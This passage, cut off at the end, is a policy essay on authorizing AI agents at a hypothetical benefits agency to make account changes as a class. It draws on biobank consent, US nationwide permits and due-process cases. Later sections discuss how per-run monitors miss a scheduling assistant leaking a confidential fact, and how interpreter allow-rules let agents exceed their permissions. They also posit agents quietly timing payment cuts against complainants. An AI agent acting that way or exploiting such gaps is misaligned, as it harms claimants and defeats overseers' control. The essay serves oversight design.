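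For the same reason, they accept broad consent only if it is also "deep", with strong ethical review and continuing communication. Donors can't use their right to withdraw if they have no idea what the biobank is doing. *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* likewise suggests that regular public information, together with a way out, may answer much of what Hofmann and Caulfield object to. (Some ethicists would go further and have broad consent expire.)

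This view also makes the donor's permission only as good as the body that receives it. Hofmann's Norwegian committee would have been that body, and it approved an unlawful study. Sheehan and colleagues are also not entirely detached, since one of them, Michael Parker, directs the Oxford ethics center that reviews applications to UK Biobank. That doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how such a body performs.

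### What institutions adopted

*Broad Consent For Research With Biological Samples* (Grady, Eckstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out a compromise reached at a 2015 workshop at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Hansson was a co-author. The proposal combined broad consent at the start, a process for overseeing and approving later research, and, where feasible, continuing information for donors. In slides about the proposal, NIH bioethicists add that most people are willing to give broad consent once and rely on independent ethics approval for the choice of studies, so they are assuming that this approval will take place.

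The US government then wrote broad consent into the Common Rule, its main regulation for research on people. Researchers had previously needed either specific consent or a waiver from an institutional review board, the US form of ethics committee. Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent* that researchers have had broad consent as a third option since January 2019, but only for storing identifiable information and samples and using them in later research. When researchers rely on it, a board still has to check that the new study falls within what the person agreed to.

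The rule gives institutions little incentive to use the new option. The two older routes remain open, and research on samples that can't be traced to a person generally needs no consent under the rule. Asking also has a drawback, because if someone refuses broad consent, no board may later waive consent for that person's identifiable material. The institution therefore has to track every refusal. A number of universities have decided not to offer broad consent.

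### How UK Biobank decides

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, and by mid-2024 more than 4,000 projects had downloaded its data. UK Biobank (2026) describes how researchers get access. A research institution must show a record of genuine health research, and staff run background checks on the people who apply. Each application describes the project and explains why it is health-related and in the public interest. The Oxford center reviews applications for ethical problems. After approval, the institution signs a contract that limits it to the approved research and forbids it to pass the data on. A single ethics approval covers the whole biobank, so projects don't need their own.

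UK Biobank's Access Committee doesn't examine every application closely. UK Biobank tells participants that its staff refer an application to the committee if it raises concerns, and that the committee can then consult ethics advisers and a panel of participants. Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Data Access Quick Guide* (2020) told applicants that UK Biobank rarely declined requests for data alone, that these requests could be broad in scope, and that they didn't go to outside experts in the subject. Projects had also become less specific after the committee began to allow exploratory research in 2016 and 2017, which let scientists search the data without a hypothesis to test. Still, somebody reads a description of each project before it starts and can refuse it.

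Donors have sometimes been surprised by what the committee allowed. Newspaper reports about insurance companies' use of the resource led 31 participants to withdraw. UK Biobank had treated insurers like other applicants, reasoning that they may do valid health research. In January 2025, after hearing from its participants' panel and ethics advisers, the Access Committee decided to stop approving insurers' applications. The original wording about health research in the public interest could support either policy, so donors depended on the committee to decide what they had agreed to.

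A more serious failure came to light in April 2026, when an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering participants' health data for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Staff found two more listings. The data included no names or addresses, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought it. All three listings traced back to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data.

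The approval process had done little to prevent this, because it reviewed projects and the harm came from what someone did during an approved project. UK Biobank's rules forbade exporting participants' data, but researchers could download their results from its platform and nobody checked what the files contained. UK Biobank also couldn't control older copies. Before 2024, about 1,500 institutions could download data to their own computers, and some 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it. The campaign group medConfidential (2026) accuses UK Biobank of losing control of its dataset, and says that it resorted to legal takedown requests because it couldn't effectively contact researchers who had published participants' data.

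UK Biobank shut the platform on 23 April and is reopening it in stages. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the breach, says UK Biobank will review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and their institutions. UK Biobank hopes to take applications for new projects again in late 2026.

Only 158 of the roughly 425,000 people whom UK Biobank contacted about the breach had confirmed their withdrawal by 22 May. Many of the rest presumably still support the research. But donors who withdrew couldn't recall data that someone had already copied, which was one of Hofmann's doubts about relying on withdrawal as a safeguard.

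### The second layer that AI actions lack

Under broad consent, donors can reasonably agree to future studies before anyone knows the details because someone else will review each study later. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems* gives the usual conditions: an ethics committee or another competent body must approve every new study, and participants must be able to withdraw at any time.

Nobody at the benefits agency will review each of 100,000 account changes a day. If the agency cited biobanks as a precedent for approving all those changes in advance, it would be copying the donor's broad consent without the committee's review of each study. The biobank debate supports the claim that advance permission can be real, but it doesn't show that approving a class of actions can replace review.

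A defender of the agency could object that this compares the wrong things. An approved UK Biobank project lasts up to three years, and nobody approves each query its researchers run. Perhaps the project corresponds to an authorized class, and the query to an account change. If so, biobanks already do what the agency wants to do.

But most queries affect no donor in particular. Calculating the average blood pressure of half a million people doesn't change anything in their lives, whereas every account change alters one claimant's record. The research action most likely to hurt individual donors is taking their data off the platform. UK Biobank has concluded that project approval isn't enough to control this, and it decided to keep the platform closed until it could check the files that researchers export.

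Those checks give UK Biobank the same problem the agency has. UK Biobank estimates that checking exports by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, over a quarter of the roughly 300 people it employs. It is starting with manual checks but is buying an "AI-enabled" decision engine, due to be completed between April and June 2027, to examine the files and reduce the need for human review. UK Biobank, the best-known example of broad consent, is therefore adding review of individual actions and expects a machine to do much of it.

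Whatever replaces the committee at the agency must, like the committee, examine details that nobody knew when the agency gave its approval, be able to refuse a change, and judge it independently of the agent that proposed it. An automated check could examine every change beforehand, but it might miss a problem that its builders hadn't thought of. People reviewing a sample of completed changes might notice such a problem, but too late for the claimants in the sample. A panel could consider each new type of change before the agents start making it, as the Access Committee considers doubtful projects, but it wouldn't see that the agents had mixed up two claimants with the same name. A claimant notified before an account closed might spot that mistake at once, if the letter arrived and the claimant was well enough to answer it.

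None of these does everything that someone reading each case carefully could do. An agency that wants its advance approval to count as much as broad consent would need to combine some of them and show that the combination catches harmful changes.

### Deciding for other people

Even with a good substitute for the committee, the agency's permission would differ from a donor's. Donors consent for themselves, whereas the agency gives permission on behalf of claimants who didn't ask it to and may never have heard of its AI agents.

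Manson's defense of fixed permission therefore doesn't help the agency. He argues that a take-it-or-leave-it offer wrongs nobody because people can refuse it, and a biobank can usually find another donor. Claimants who depend on their payments can't realistically refuse, and nobody made them an offer. Being able to withdraw doesn't make up for this, because a claimant who left the benefits system would lose an income, while a UK Biobank participant who withdraws loses only a part in the research.

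The agency has to rely on its legal powers instead, but Sheehan's list of what a donor should know is still useful. Claimants can reasonably expect to know what the agents are for, who sets their limits and how to challenge a decision. Without that information, they would struggle to object.

### Few studies and a lot of time

Biobanks also make decisions far less often than the agency's agents do. Our Future Health, a British biobank with more than 2.8 million participants, lists the studies that its independent Access Board approves. It announced seven in July (*7 new studies are accessing our data*, 2026) and two in August (*2 new studies approved to start work with our data*, 2026), for a total of 81 live studies. UK Biobank's 4,000 projects over 12 years come to fewer than one a day, while the agency's agents make about 4,000 changes in an hour.

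Biobank studies start slowly enough that people can read about one, complain, and get the rules changed before many more like it begin. UK Biobank's decision on insurers required debate among its Access Committee, ethics advisers and participants' panel. If the agency took just a month to reconsider a rule for its agents, the agents would make 3 million more account changes in that time, about 300 of them seriously harmful.

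## Choosing which actions to approve as a class

For about 50 years, environmental regulators have approved whole categories of activity in advance, usually without a committee reviewing each project afterwards. This makes them a closer precedent for the benefits agency than biobanks are.

### General and specific permits

A permit allows something that the law would otherwise forbid. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, distinguish two kinds. To get a specific permit, an applicant describes a project, the regulator investigates it, and work can't start until the regulator approves. With a general permit, the regulator describes a category of activity before anyone applies, and people whose activity fits may go ahead unless the regulator intervenes. Unlike an exemption, a general permit lets the regulator attach conditions and single out a particular project for closer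 review.

Before issuing a general permit, the regulator has to study the harm that the whole category is likely to do, publish a draft and answer objections. After that, each use takes the regulator very little work. Specific permits take less work to set up but more work for each use. General permits therefore suit high volumes better. If the benefits agency spent $1 million studying a class that covered 80,000 changes a day, the study would cost about 3 cents per change in its first year.

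Biber and Ruhl say a regulator should choose between broad authorization and case-by-case review based on how much harm the activity can do and how much that harm varies across cases.

| | Cases differ little | Cases differ a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | General permit | Something in between |
| High risk | Something in between | Specific permit |

Their reasoning depends on what they call tailoring. A regulator who studies one project can fit the terms to it, for instance by moving a dock away from a spawning ground. This is worth the expense only if the harm is large and the right terms differ from place to place. If every mooring buoy does the same slight damage, the regulator learns nothing from studying the thousandth application. An intermediate arrangement might require people to give notice and wait before they start.

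Seven considerations can further favor general permits. For example, individual applications may burden small businesses too heavily, or the regulator may have no use for the information in them. Biber and Ruhl advise against relying on any one of these considerations alone, especially political resistance to regulation.

*The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*, published in The Regulatory Review, also argues that general permits will spread because more and more problems consist of small harms from very many sources. The US Environmental Protection Agency once estimated that 6 million sources of greenhouse gases might need permits under the Clean Air Act. The benefits agency faces similar numbers, but its harms are less uniform. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, while a missing $200 can inconvenience one claimant and leave another without food for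 a week.

### How a nationwide permit works

Biber and Ruhl's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. Under the Clean Water Act, anyone who wants to put rock, sand or other fill into the country's protected waters needs the Corps' permission. Since 1977, the Corps has given much of this permission through nationwide permits, which are general permits that cover the whole country. The law allows these permits only for similar activities that do minimal environmental harm, both separately and cumulatively. The cumulative condition matters because a hundred sea walls could ruin a coast even if each one barely affected it.

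The current set, in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026), contains 57 permits, for activities as different as mooring buoys, boat ramps and surface coal mining. They came into force in March 2026 and last five years. The process has several stages:

1. Headquarters drafts the permits and takes comments from the public. In 2025 it allowed 30 days and received about 200 individual letters.
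2. For each permit, headquarters estimates how often people will use it over five years and how many acres of water and wetland they will affect.
3. The Corps' regional divisions may add conditions for local waters or suspend a permit in their area. Their conditions can only make a permit stricter.
4. People start using the permits. The Corps expects about 31,700 uses a year by people who don't have to tell it anything, and another 21,700 by people who send a notice first.
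5. Staff in one of 39 district offices read each notice. They may confirm that the permit applies, add conditions such as a ban on work in certain seasons, or require an individual permit. If they don't reply within 45 days, the project can usually go ahead.
6. District staff keep track of the total effect in each area. If it approaches more than minimal harm, they can ask their division to restrict the permit there.

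For some risks, the lack of a reply does not count as approval. A private developer whose project might affect an endangered species or a historic site has to wait for a written answer, however long it takes.

The Corps does much more than give a single approval in advance, since in about two cases in five someone there reads a description of the project before work starts. The agency couldn't apply the 45-day wait to every change, because its agents would make 4.5 million changes in that time, but it could use a shorter wait for a few kinds of change. The agency would have more complete records than the Corps because its computers would log every change, while the Corps has to estimate how often people use a permit without notifying it.

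### What individual review costs

*The Economics of Environmental Regulation by Licensing* (Sunding and Zilberman, 2002) compared the two routes and found that individual permits took more than two years. Justice Antonin Scalia quoted its figures in *Rapanos v. United States* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2006). The Corps' latest figures are lower, but the individual route is still much slower and more expensive.

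| | Individual permit | Nationwide permit |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, 2002 study | 788 days | 313 days |
| Average cost to the applicant, 2002 study | $271,596 | $28,915 |
| Average time, fiscal year 2024 | 253 days | 55 days |
| Cost to the applicant, in 2024 dollars | $21,157 to $42,314 | $5,289 to $17,631 |

The two sets of figures don't show how much faster the Corps has become. Sunding and Zilberman's 788 days include 383 that the applicant spent preparing the application, whereas the Corps starts counting when it receives a complete application. The Corps made its cost estimates in 2001 and has adjusted them for inflation, and its range for individual permits covers only projects that affect up to 3 acres of wetland. When a commenter asked for new research, the Corps replied that it uses reliable data.

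Nor is the whole gap due to the procedure. Projects that need individual permits tend to be bigger and more damaging, so they would take longer under any system. The Corps does think the gap has a useful effect, because it gives developers a reason to shrink a project until it qualifies for the faster route. (It may also tempt them to divide a large project into small ones, a common complaint about pipelines.)

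The applicant's bills are only part of the cost of a permit review. In Regulation (2003), Sunding describes an imaginary development of 1,000 homes on land that includes 40 acres of wetland. Preparing and negotiating the permit costs $500,000, and making up for the lost wetland brings the developer's expenses to $2 million. But the review also cuts the project to 900 homes and delays it by two years, so buyers and developers lose $19.5 million in total, including $12.5 million from the delay. Sunding leaves out the value of the wetland that the review saves, so the example doesn't show whether the review is worthwhile.

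Delay would matter at the benefits agency too, but there the claimants would do the waiting. Biber and Ruhl suggest that burdensome paperwork can usefully discourage activities that do harm and bring little benefit. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, objects that a tax would discourage them just as well without wasting anyone's time. Paperwork wouldn't even discourage AI agents, because they can file a thousand requests for approval as easily as one.

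### Whether agencies abuse general permits

*General Permits* (Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette 2016), a reply to Biber and Ruhl, accepts the theory but argues that in practice the Corps has strong incentives to use general permits more broadly than the theory justifies. General permits require fewer staff and spare the Corps political fights. Environmental groups can afford to challenge only a few of them in court. Since Congress never defined "minimal" harm, the Corps largely decides what counts.

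Sapp and Lipscomb's example is Nationwide Permit 13, which covers sea walls and similar structures. The permit limited how much material a builder could place along each foot of shore, but a district engineer could waive that limit by finding in writing that the harm would be minimal. They had a stake in the argument because they worked for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which was suing the Corps over this permit at the time.

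Another critic, Fuschino, objects in *Mountaintop Coal Mining and the Clean Water Act* that the Corps used Nationwide Permit 21 to let mining companies dispose of material from mountaintop mines, despite the serious environmental effects, and that courts upheld this. Gerrish (2023), in *The Case for Vetoing General Permits under Section 404(c)*, points out that the EPA can check the Corps by vetoing its permits but has never vetoed a general one.

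Pressure to widen the permits continues. One day after the 2026 permits took effect, the Corps asked the public for ways to make the program more efficient, including by reducing unnecessary review, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). When many commenters complained that the permits cover activities that are too different from one another, the Corps answered that it interprets the law's phrase "similar in nature" broadly for practical reasons. Its permit for commercial developments now lists data centers and pharmaceutical factories as examples.

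The best reply is that these are failures to follow the conditions for a general permit. Mountaintop mining does not belong in the low-risk row of Biber and Ruhl's table. The Corps has also corrected itself at least once. Nationwide Permit 26 covered work of any kind in isolated waters and the upper reaches of streams. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (1996) acknowledged concern about the damage done under it and set out to replace it with permits for particular activities, and today's list has no Permit 26.

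Courts also intervene. Crowell & Moring's *An Uncertain Outlook for General Permitting Under the Clean Water Act* describes a case in which citizen groups challenged how the EPA ran its own general permits, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2003 that the EPA had violated the law.

Individual review also has critics. Biber and Ruhl wrote the longer 2014 version of their article partly to answer the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who called permitting a "racket" because officials can use their discretion to extract concessions. In *Rapanos*, Scalia complained that the Corps judges individual applications with "the discretion of an enlightened despot". A general permit leaves officials less discretion because anyone who meets its conditions may proceed.

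The alternative to a general permit may also be no regulation. In the 1970s the EPA tried to exempt large numbers of small polluters because it couldn't process a permit for each. An environmental group sued and proposed general permits instead, and in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Costle* (1977) the judges agreed that the EPA could use them.

The critics are still right about incentives, and the benefits agency would have the same ones. It would need fewer reviewers with each kind of account change it moved into an authorized class, and few claimants would know enough to object. Managers shouldn't be the only people deciding which changes are minor when their budget depends on that decision.

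### When a person is owed a hearing

A builder who wants a boat ramp is asking for permission, whereas a claimant whose payments stop has had something taken away. US constitutional law may entitle the claimant to be heard, depending on whether the government is making a general rule or deciding about a particular person.

Two cases from Denver show when a government must hear people individually before it acts. In the first, *Londoner v. City and County of Denver* (1908), landowners objected to a charge for paving their street. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could decide to pave without hearing them, but had to hear them on how much each should pay. Written complaints weren't enough, because the landowners were entitled to argue their case and, if necessary, bring evidence.

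The second case, *Bi-Metallic Investment Company v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), arose when state officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40% and an owner demanded a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the demand. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give everyone a direct voice in it, so they have to rely on their power over the officials who make the rule. In *Londoner*, by contrast, the city had singled out a small number of people, each on individual grounds.

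Under *Bi-Metallic*, large numbers alone do not justify skipping hearings. If the agency's AI agents stop 5,000 people's payments because they infer that each person has moved abroad, they have made 5,000 decisions about individuals, even if one model makes them all in a minute. By contrast, raising every claimant's payment by 3% is a rule, although it changes far more accounts.

Most benefits decisions mix the two, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). *SSR 83-46c* (1983), the Social Security Administration's summary of the case, describes the claimant as a 52-year-old hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure. A judge at the agency found that she couldn't return to her old job but could still do light work. He then had to decide whether the economy had jobs for someone like her. Vocational experts used to testify about this at each hearing, but the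 agency had replaced them with guidelines that gave the answer for each combination of age, education, work experience and physical capacity.

The Court upheld the guidelines. Whether such jobs exist has the same answer for everyone with the same characteristics, so a rule can settle it as fairly as an expert at each hearing. The claimant still had a hearing to determine what she could physically do, and she could argue there that the guidelines didn't fit her case.

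An authorizing body can divide an account change in the same way. The effect of a $300 rise in monthly earnings on a payment is a question that applies to every claimant, so agents can apply the rule a million times without anyone approving each use. Whether a particular claimant's earnings rose is a question about her alone. It needs no hearing if she reported the rise herself, but she may want to dispute it if an agent inferred it by matching her name against an employer's records.

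Later cases address when the hearing must take place. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required one before officials cut off welfare payments to people in need. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let officials stop disability payments first and hold the full hearing afterwards. A clerk's 3-minute review, in which the claimant takes no part, would not meet the requirements of either case.

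### When a review is worth its cost

Where no hearing is due, the agency can compare the cost of review with the harm it prevents. Suppose reviewers stop 80% of the seriously harmful changes and each review takes 3 minutes at $60 an hour, or $3. At the agency's harm rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewing 10,000 changes costs $30,000 and prevents an average of 0.8 serious harms, which is $37,500 per harm prevented. If a typical serious harm costs less than that, the reviews cost more than they save.

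The same reasoning gives a simple test. Individual review pays when

harm rate × catch rate × size of harm > cost of a review

If the harm would be $5,000, the left side is 0.0001 × 0.8 × $5,000, or $0.40. Reviewing each change would mean spending $3 to prevent $0.40 of harm on average, so the agency should approve such changes as a class. If the harm would be $1,000,000, the left side is $80, and the agency should review each one. The two cases illustrate Biber and Ruhl's point about tailoring.

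An 80% catch rate is generous. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 13.6%, and at that rate a harm would have to exceed about $220,000 to justify a $3 review. The calculation should also count only what the reviewer adds to any other safeguard. If the agency had an automated check like Anthropic's, and its reviewers added as little to it as the testers did (6 commands in 1,053), the break-even harm would rise to about $5.3 million.

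The cost of review should also include the harm done when reviewers refuse correct changes, as they sometimes do. If this happened in 1% of reviews, and each wrongful refusal cost a claimant $50 in delay and trouble, it would add about $0.50 to the average cost of a review. That alone is more than the $0.40 of harm that a review prevents in the first example. Sunding's housing development suggests that people who count only the reviewer's time will miss most of the cost.

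The average harm rate also depends on which changes it covers. A rate of 1 in 10,000 for all account changes could hide a small group in which 1 in 200 is harmful. Biber and Ruhl's concern with variation applies here, since a class whose members differ widely will contain some actions that deserve review even though the average action doesn't.

### Where the test fails

The test assigns harm a dollar value, which assumes that money can repair it. An agency can repay a missed $5,000, but it can't undo an eviction or a hospital stay caused by going without medicine. Such harm can only be prevented before the action, so the authorizing body has reason to require a person's approval even when the test favors going without it. The number of cases may be manageable. If 0.8% of account changes were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, there would be 800 irreversible changes a day,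 and seven reviewers could spend 3 minutes on each.

The answer also depends on the harm rate, which may be unknown. With a $5,000 harm and an 80% catch rate, review is worth its cost once the harm rate passes about 1 in 1,330, so the agency could reach the wrong conclusion if it underestimated the rate by a factor of eight. Errors about that large are easy to make. If the agency counted only the harmful changes that its reviewers stopped, and they caught 13.6%, it would record about 1.4 a day when the true number was 10. That estimate would be too low by a factor of seven, and poor reviewing would have made the agents look safe. When the agents start doing something new, the agency has no record from which to estimate the rate. Review is then worth more than the harm it prevents, because it also shows the agency what the agents get wrong. Biber and Ruhl count this kind of information among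 the main benefits of specific permits.

Some people's right to a hearing from the agency doesn't depend on its cost. The landowners in *Londoner* didn't have to show that hearing them would save Denver money. In *Mathews*, the Court used a test similar to the one above, weighing the claimant's interest and the risk of error against the government's expense, but it did so to decide what kind of hearing people should get and when. Someone who stands to lose benefits for reasons specific to them gets a hearing in some form, even if hearings as a whole cost more than they recover.

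The hardest failure to see is correlated error, where one cause produces the same mistake in many cases. Human caseworkers make different mistakes on different days, but copies of one AI model process the same form in the same way, so if one copy gets it wrong, the others probably will too.

Suppose the agency's 10 harmful changes a day were independent of one another. The daily count would pass 20 only about once in 630 days. Now suppose instead that the agents make no serious errors all year except on one morning, when a software update makes them misread a date and stop 3,650 people's payments. The yearly total and average harm rate are the same, so the test gives the same result, but the two years are very different for claimants. At 18 cases a day, an appeals panel would need more than 200 days to hear all 3,650. Each mistake would last longer, and so do more harm, because there were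 so many at once.

Australia's Robodebt scheme spread welfare recipients' annual earnings evenly over the year to estimate their fortnightly earnings, then demanded money back from those who seemed to have been overpaid. The method was wrong for anyone with irregular work, and a computer repeated it at scale. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic on one of those debts would have found it correct, because the mistake was in the method.

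Correlated errors can also make a small number of reviews far more valuable than the test implies. On the bad morning, 3.65% of the day's changes would be wrong. If reviewers with an 80% catch rate checked 200 changes picked at random, they would almost certainly catch at least one error, and would probably catch five or six with the same misread date. Even with a 13.6% catch rate, they would have about a 63% chance of catching one. Those 200 reviews would cost $600, and if someone recognized the pattern, the agency could stop the agents and restore the payments. Reviewing the other 99,800 changes would cost nearly $300,000 and add very little. The test treats every review as equally valuable, which is correct only when one mistake gives no information about others.

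### Sorting the account changes

To apply this, the agency needs separate figures for each kind of change. The figures below are invented, but they add up to the 100,000 changes and 10 serious harms a day. Payment adjustments appear in two rows because they vary so much. A "large" one cuts a payment by more than half or creates a debt the claimant couldn't soon repay. The table assumes an 80% catch rate.

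| Kind of change | Changes a day | Seriously harmful | Size of each harm | Harm prevented per review | Cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address correction | 80,000 | 2 | $2,000 | $0.04 | $3 |
| Small payment adjustment | 18,500 | 1 | $2,000 | $0.09 | $3 |
| Large payment adjustment | 1,000 | 4 | $5,000 | $16 | $3 |
| Account closure | 500 | 3 | $20,000 | $96 | $30 |

Address corrections belong in an authorized class. They are similar to one another, a wrong one is usually easy to reverse, and the claimant has normally supplied the new address. But if a claimant is hiding from a violent partner, one letter to the wrong house could reveal where that person lives, and no later correction would help. The agency should therefore keep protected addresses out of the class.

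Small payment adjustments can also be approved as a class when the agents are applying a settled rule to facts that the claimant reported. Large ones should go to a reviewer, which lets the agency cover four of the five harmful adjustments by reviewing about one adjustment in 20.

Account closures meet every criterion for individual decisions. The harm is large, the circumstances vary, and the loss may be impossible to repair. Most closures also rest on a personal fact that the claimant could dispute. The half hour listed in the table for each closure is enough time to telephone the claimant. The agency should tell claimants before it closes their accounts and offer a hearing to those who object. Closures that claimants request are simpler, once someone has confirmed that the request is genuine and that the agent has the right person.

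Reviewing the large adjustments and the closures would take 300 hours a day and require 50 reviewers instead of 834, and it would cover seven of the 10 harmful changes. A $3 review of a large adjustment is worth its cost only if reviewers catch at least 15% of the harmful ones, and a $30 review of a closure only if they catch at least 25%. Anthropic's testers would have met neither threshold. The phone call is meant to raise the catch rate, since a claimant can point out a mistake that the file doesn't show.

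That leaves 98,500 changes a day that no person would see in advance. If the agents began dropping apartment numbers from addresses, they could misdirect tens of thousands of letters before the first complaint arrived, even though no single correction would have justified a $3 review.

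## Writing the limits of the authorized class

An official at the benefits agency might sum up the plan for small payment adjustments as "let the agents handle routine changes in earnings". A caseworker would know roughly what that meant, but AI agents need a boundary that puts each of 18,500 adjustments a day inside or outside the authorized class, including kinds its writers didn't anticipate.

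*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) compares the person who writes such a boundary to an investor who sets buy and sell prices for shares in advance. The investor never sees the individual trades but can fairly be held responsible for them, having already made the decision. This works because a price limit is exact, unlike a phrase such as "routine changes."

### The delegation envelope

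Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give the name *delegation envelope* to the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. They point out that "notify the customer" could mean drafting a message, sending it, or asking for permission to send it. They therefore define an action by its operation, object and content, the role in which the agent acts, the tool it uses and the time. An action is inside the envelope only if it meets four conditions:

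- **Meaning:** it does what the person asked for.
- **Evidence:** it relies on sources that the institution accepts and that are recent enough.
- **Procedure:** the agent follows the permitted method, including any required checks.
- **Authority:** the agent's role allows it to take the action.

In plain notation, for an action *a*:

*a* is inside if meaning(*a*) AND evidence(*a*) AND procedure(*a*) AND authority(*a*)

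One example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The new flight must arrive before the meeting starts and be in the same cabin class. The agent must use the current booking record, the current travel policy and flight data less than 15 minutes old. It must check the policy before it searches, and release any held fare if it asks for approval and doesn't get it. It may rebook without approval only if the trip is domestic and the new fare is at most $200 higher. The table applies these conditions to invented domestic flights in the right cabin.

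| Flight | Condition that fails | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| $140 more, arrives two hours early, data 5 minutes old | None | Hold the fare and draft a message |
| The same flight, data 40 minutes old | Evidence | Look up the fare again |
| $90 more, arrives after the meeting starts | Meaning | Keep searching |
| $260 more, arrives in time | Authority | Ask a person |

Only one of the three failures needs a person's attention. Even for the first flight, the agent may hold the fare but not buy the ticket.

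An agent often can't be certain that a condition holds, for example when it has to interpret a letter. Armesto and Kolb's second formula replaces certainty with a probability:

*a* is inside if Pr[all four conditions hold for *a*] ≥ threshold(severity of *a*)

The confidence threshold for a more severe action is at least as high as for a less severe one. The probability covers all four conditions together, so small doubts add up. An agent that is 98% sure of each condition, independently, is only about 92% sure of all four. That might be enough to hold a fare, which the agent can release, but not to cut someone's income.

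Armesto and Kolb don't say how to set the threshold, but the earlier test for when a review is worth its cost suggests a way. If an action outside the envelope does the full harm, the agent should act alone only when its confidence is at least

1 − cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × size of harm)

If a review costs $3 and catches 80% of harmful actions, the threshold is about 81% for a $20 harm, 99.8% for a $2,000 harm and 99.9% for a $5,000 harm.

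The higher figures are hard to rely on. The agency would have to check many thousands of an agent's decisions to find out whether it is wrong only once in 1,000 cases when it reports 99.9% confidence. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that such estimates can be badly calibrated or gamed, and their paper proposes experiments but reports none. The agency should use a fixed condition, such as an amount or a date, where one is available, and keep probabilities for questions that need interpretation.

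### Lists, purposes and risks

The simplest boundary is a closed list of permitted actions. Utah, for instance, lists the drugs for which an AI system may renew a prescription. Anyone can check whether a drug is on the list, and a drug omitted by mistake stays off limits.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) builds a list into a standard form, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organization fills in one for each use of an agent. Its seven sections cover:

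- A: the agent's identity and scope
- B: the workflow, users, data and jurisdictions
- C: its authority
- D: the technical controls
- E: the evidence required before release or any expansion
- F: monitoring, incidents and changes
- G: sign-offs and the schedule for renewing them

Section C sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited ones. The section is complete only when every action with serious consequences has a checkpoint and someone to approve it.

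Lists of permitted actions account poorly for circumstances. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a list of permitted tools restricts an agent the same way regardless of what it has already done. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that uploads code with a standard command. The upload is routine if the code goes to the team's private repository, but a leak if it goes to a public one.

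Extra conditions help only with what they measure. Blycha and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Noam Kolt's example of an agent that runs an online business. A limit on the value of each deal and a list of approved trading partners would not stop the agent from misleading customers about prices.

A description by purpose could rule that out, but a breach of purpose may be impossible to see in any single action. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, using the example of a scheduling assistant. The assistant may tell others when its user is free, but the reason the user is busy must not affect what it offers. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, identical except that the meeting is a confidential interview, the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free, so each message is acceptable on its own,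 but the assistant changed its offer because of a fact it had no permission to use.

A monitor that examines one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can't detect this kind of breach, however capable it is. Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the assistant's steps one by one. Eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the other blocked a step in three trials. When the same models saw both runs side by side, eight caught the breach every time and one caught it in 17 of 30 trials.

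Something similar could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose the rules allow a payment cut to start this month or next, and the agents choose this month for claimants who have complained about the agency. Every cut would comply with the rules, and only a comparison of similar claimants would reveal the pattern. Preventing this is easier than detecting it, because an agent with no access to the complaints file can't let complaints affect the date.

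The agency could also describe the class by risk and permit "low-risk changes". This would cover cases that nobody had listed, but the agents it was trying to limit would decide what the phrase meant. The Army Corps of Engineers has similar freedom to decide what counts as "minimal" environmental harm, and its critics think it has interpreted the word too generously.

Blycha and colleagues would pair a fixed condition with a standard in ordinary language. If an action meets the condition but seems to breach the standard, it goes to a person. For payment adjustments, the agency could list the permitted operations, state their purpose, and escalate any adjustment that doesn't seem to serve it.

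### When a narrow rule covers nearly everything

One broad entry can make a whole list of authorized actions broad. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed every shell command (a typed instruction that controls a computer), and another 43% had a rule that allowed a programming language interpreter, such as Python or Node. Anthropic considers interpreter rules essentially equivalent in practice to allowing everything. An agent that may run Python can write a program that starts commands the user never allowed.

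These two groups make up nearly all of the 49.5% who had any standing rule for shell commands, so most people who tried to define a class had defined one with almost no limit. Many probably didn't mean to. A rule that names one program looks narrow, and the request that prompted it may have been for a harmless script. (Anthropic's automated check now sets such rules aside while it is running.)

The agency's software could have a similar problem. Suppose its list permits a function called "recalculate payment", which works out what a claimant is due and closes the account if the answer is zero. An agent with permission to make small adjustments could then close accounts, the action that most needs a person's decision. To find such entries, someone has to consider the worst use of each function rather than rely on its name.

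### Why approved steps can make an unapproved sequence

Even a list without such traps covers actions one at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes *local* violations, which are evident from the proposed action, from *cumulative* ones, which are evident only in light of earlier events. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that moves up several patients' discharges, each justified, which together breach an overall limit on observation time.

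Armesto and Kolb state the general point as a proposition. For a sequence of actions *a*₁ to *a*ₖ:

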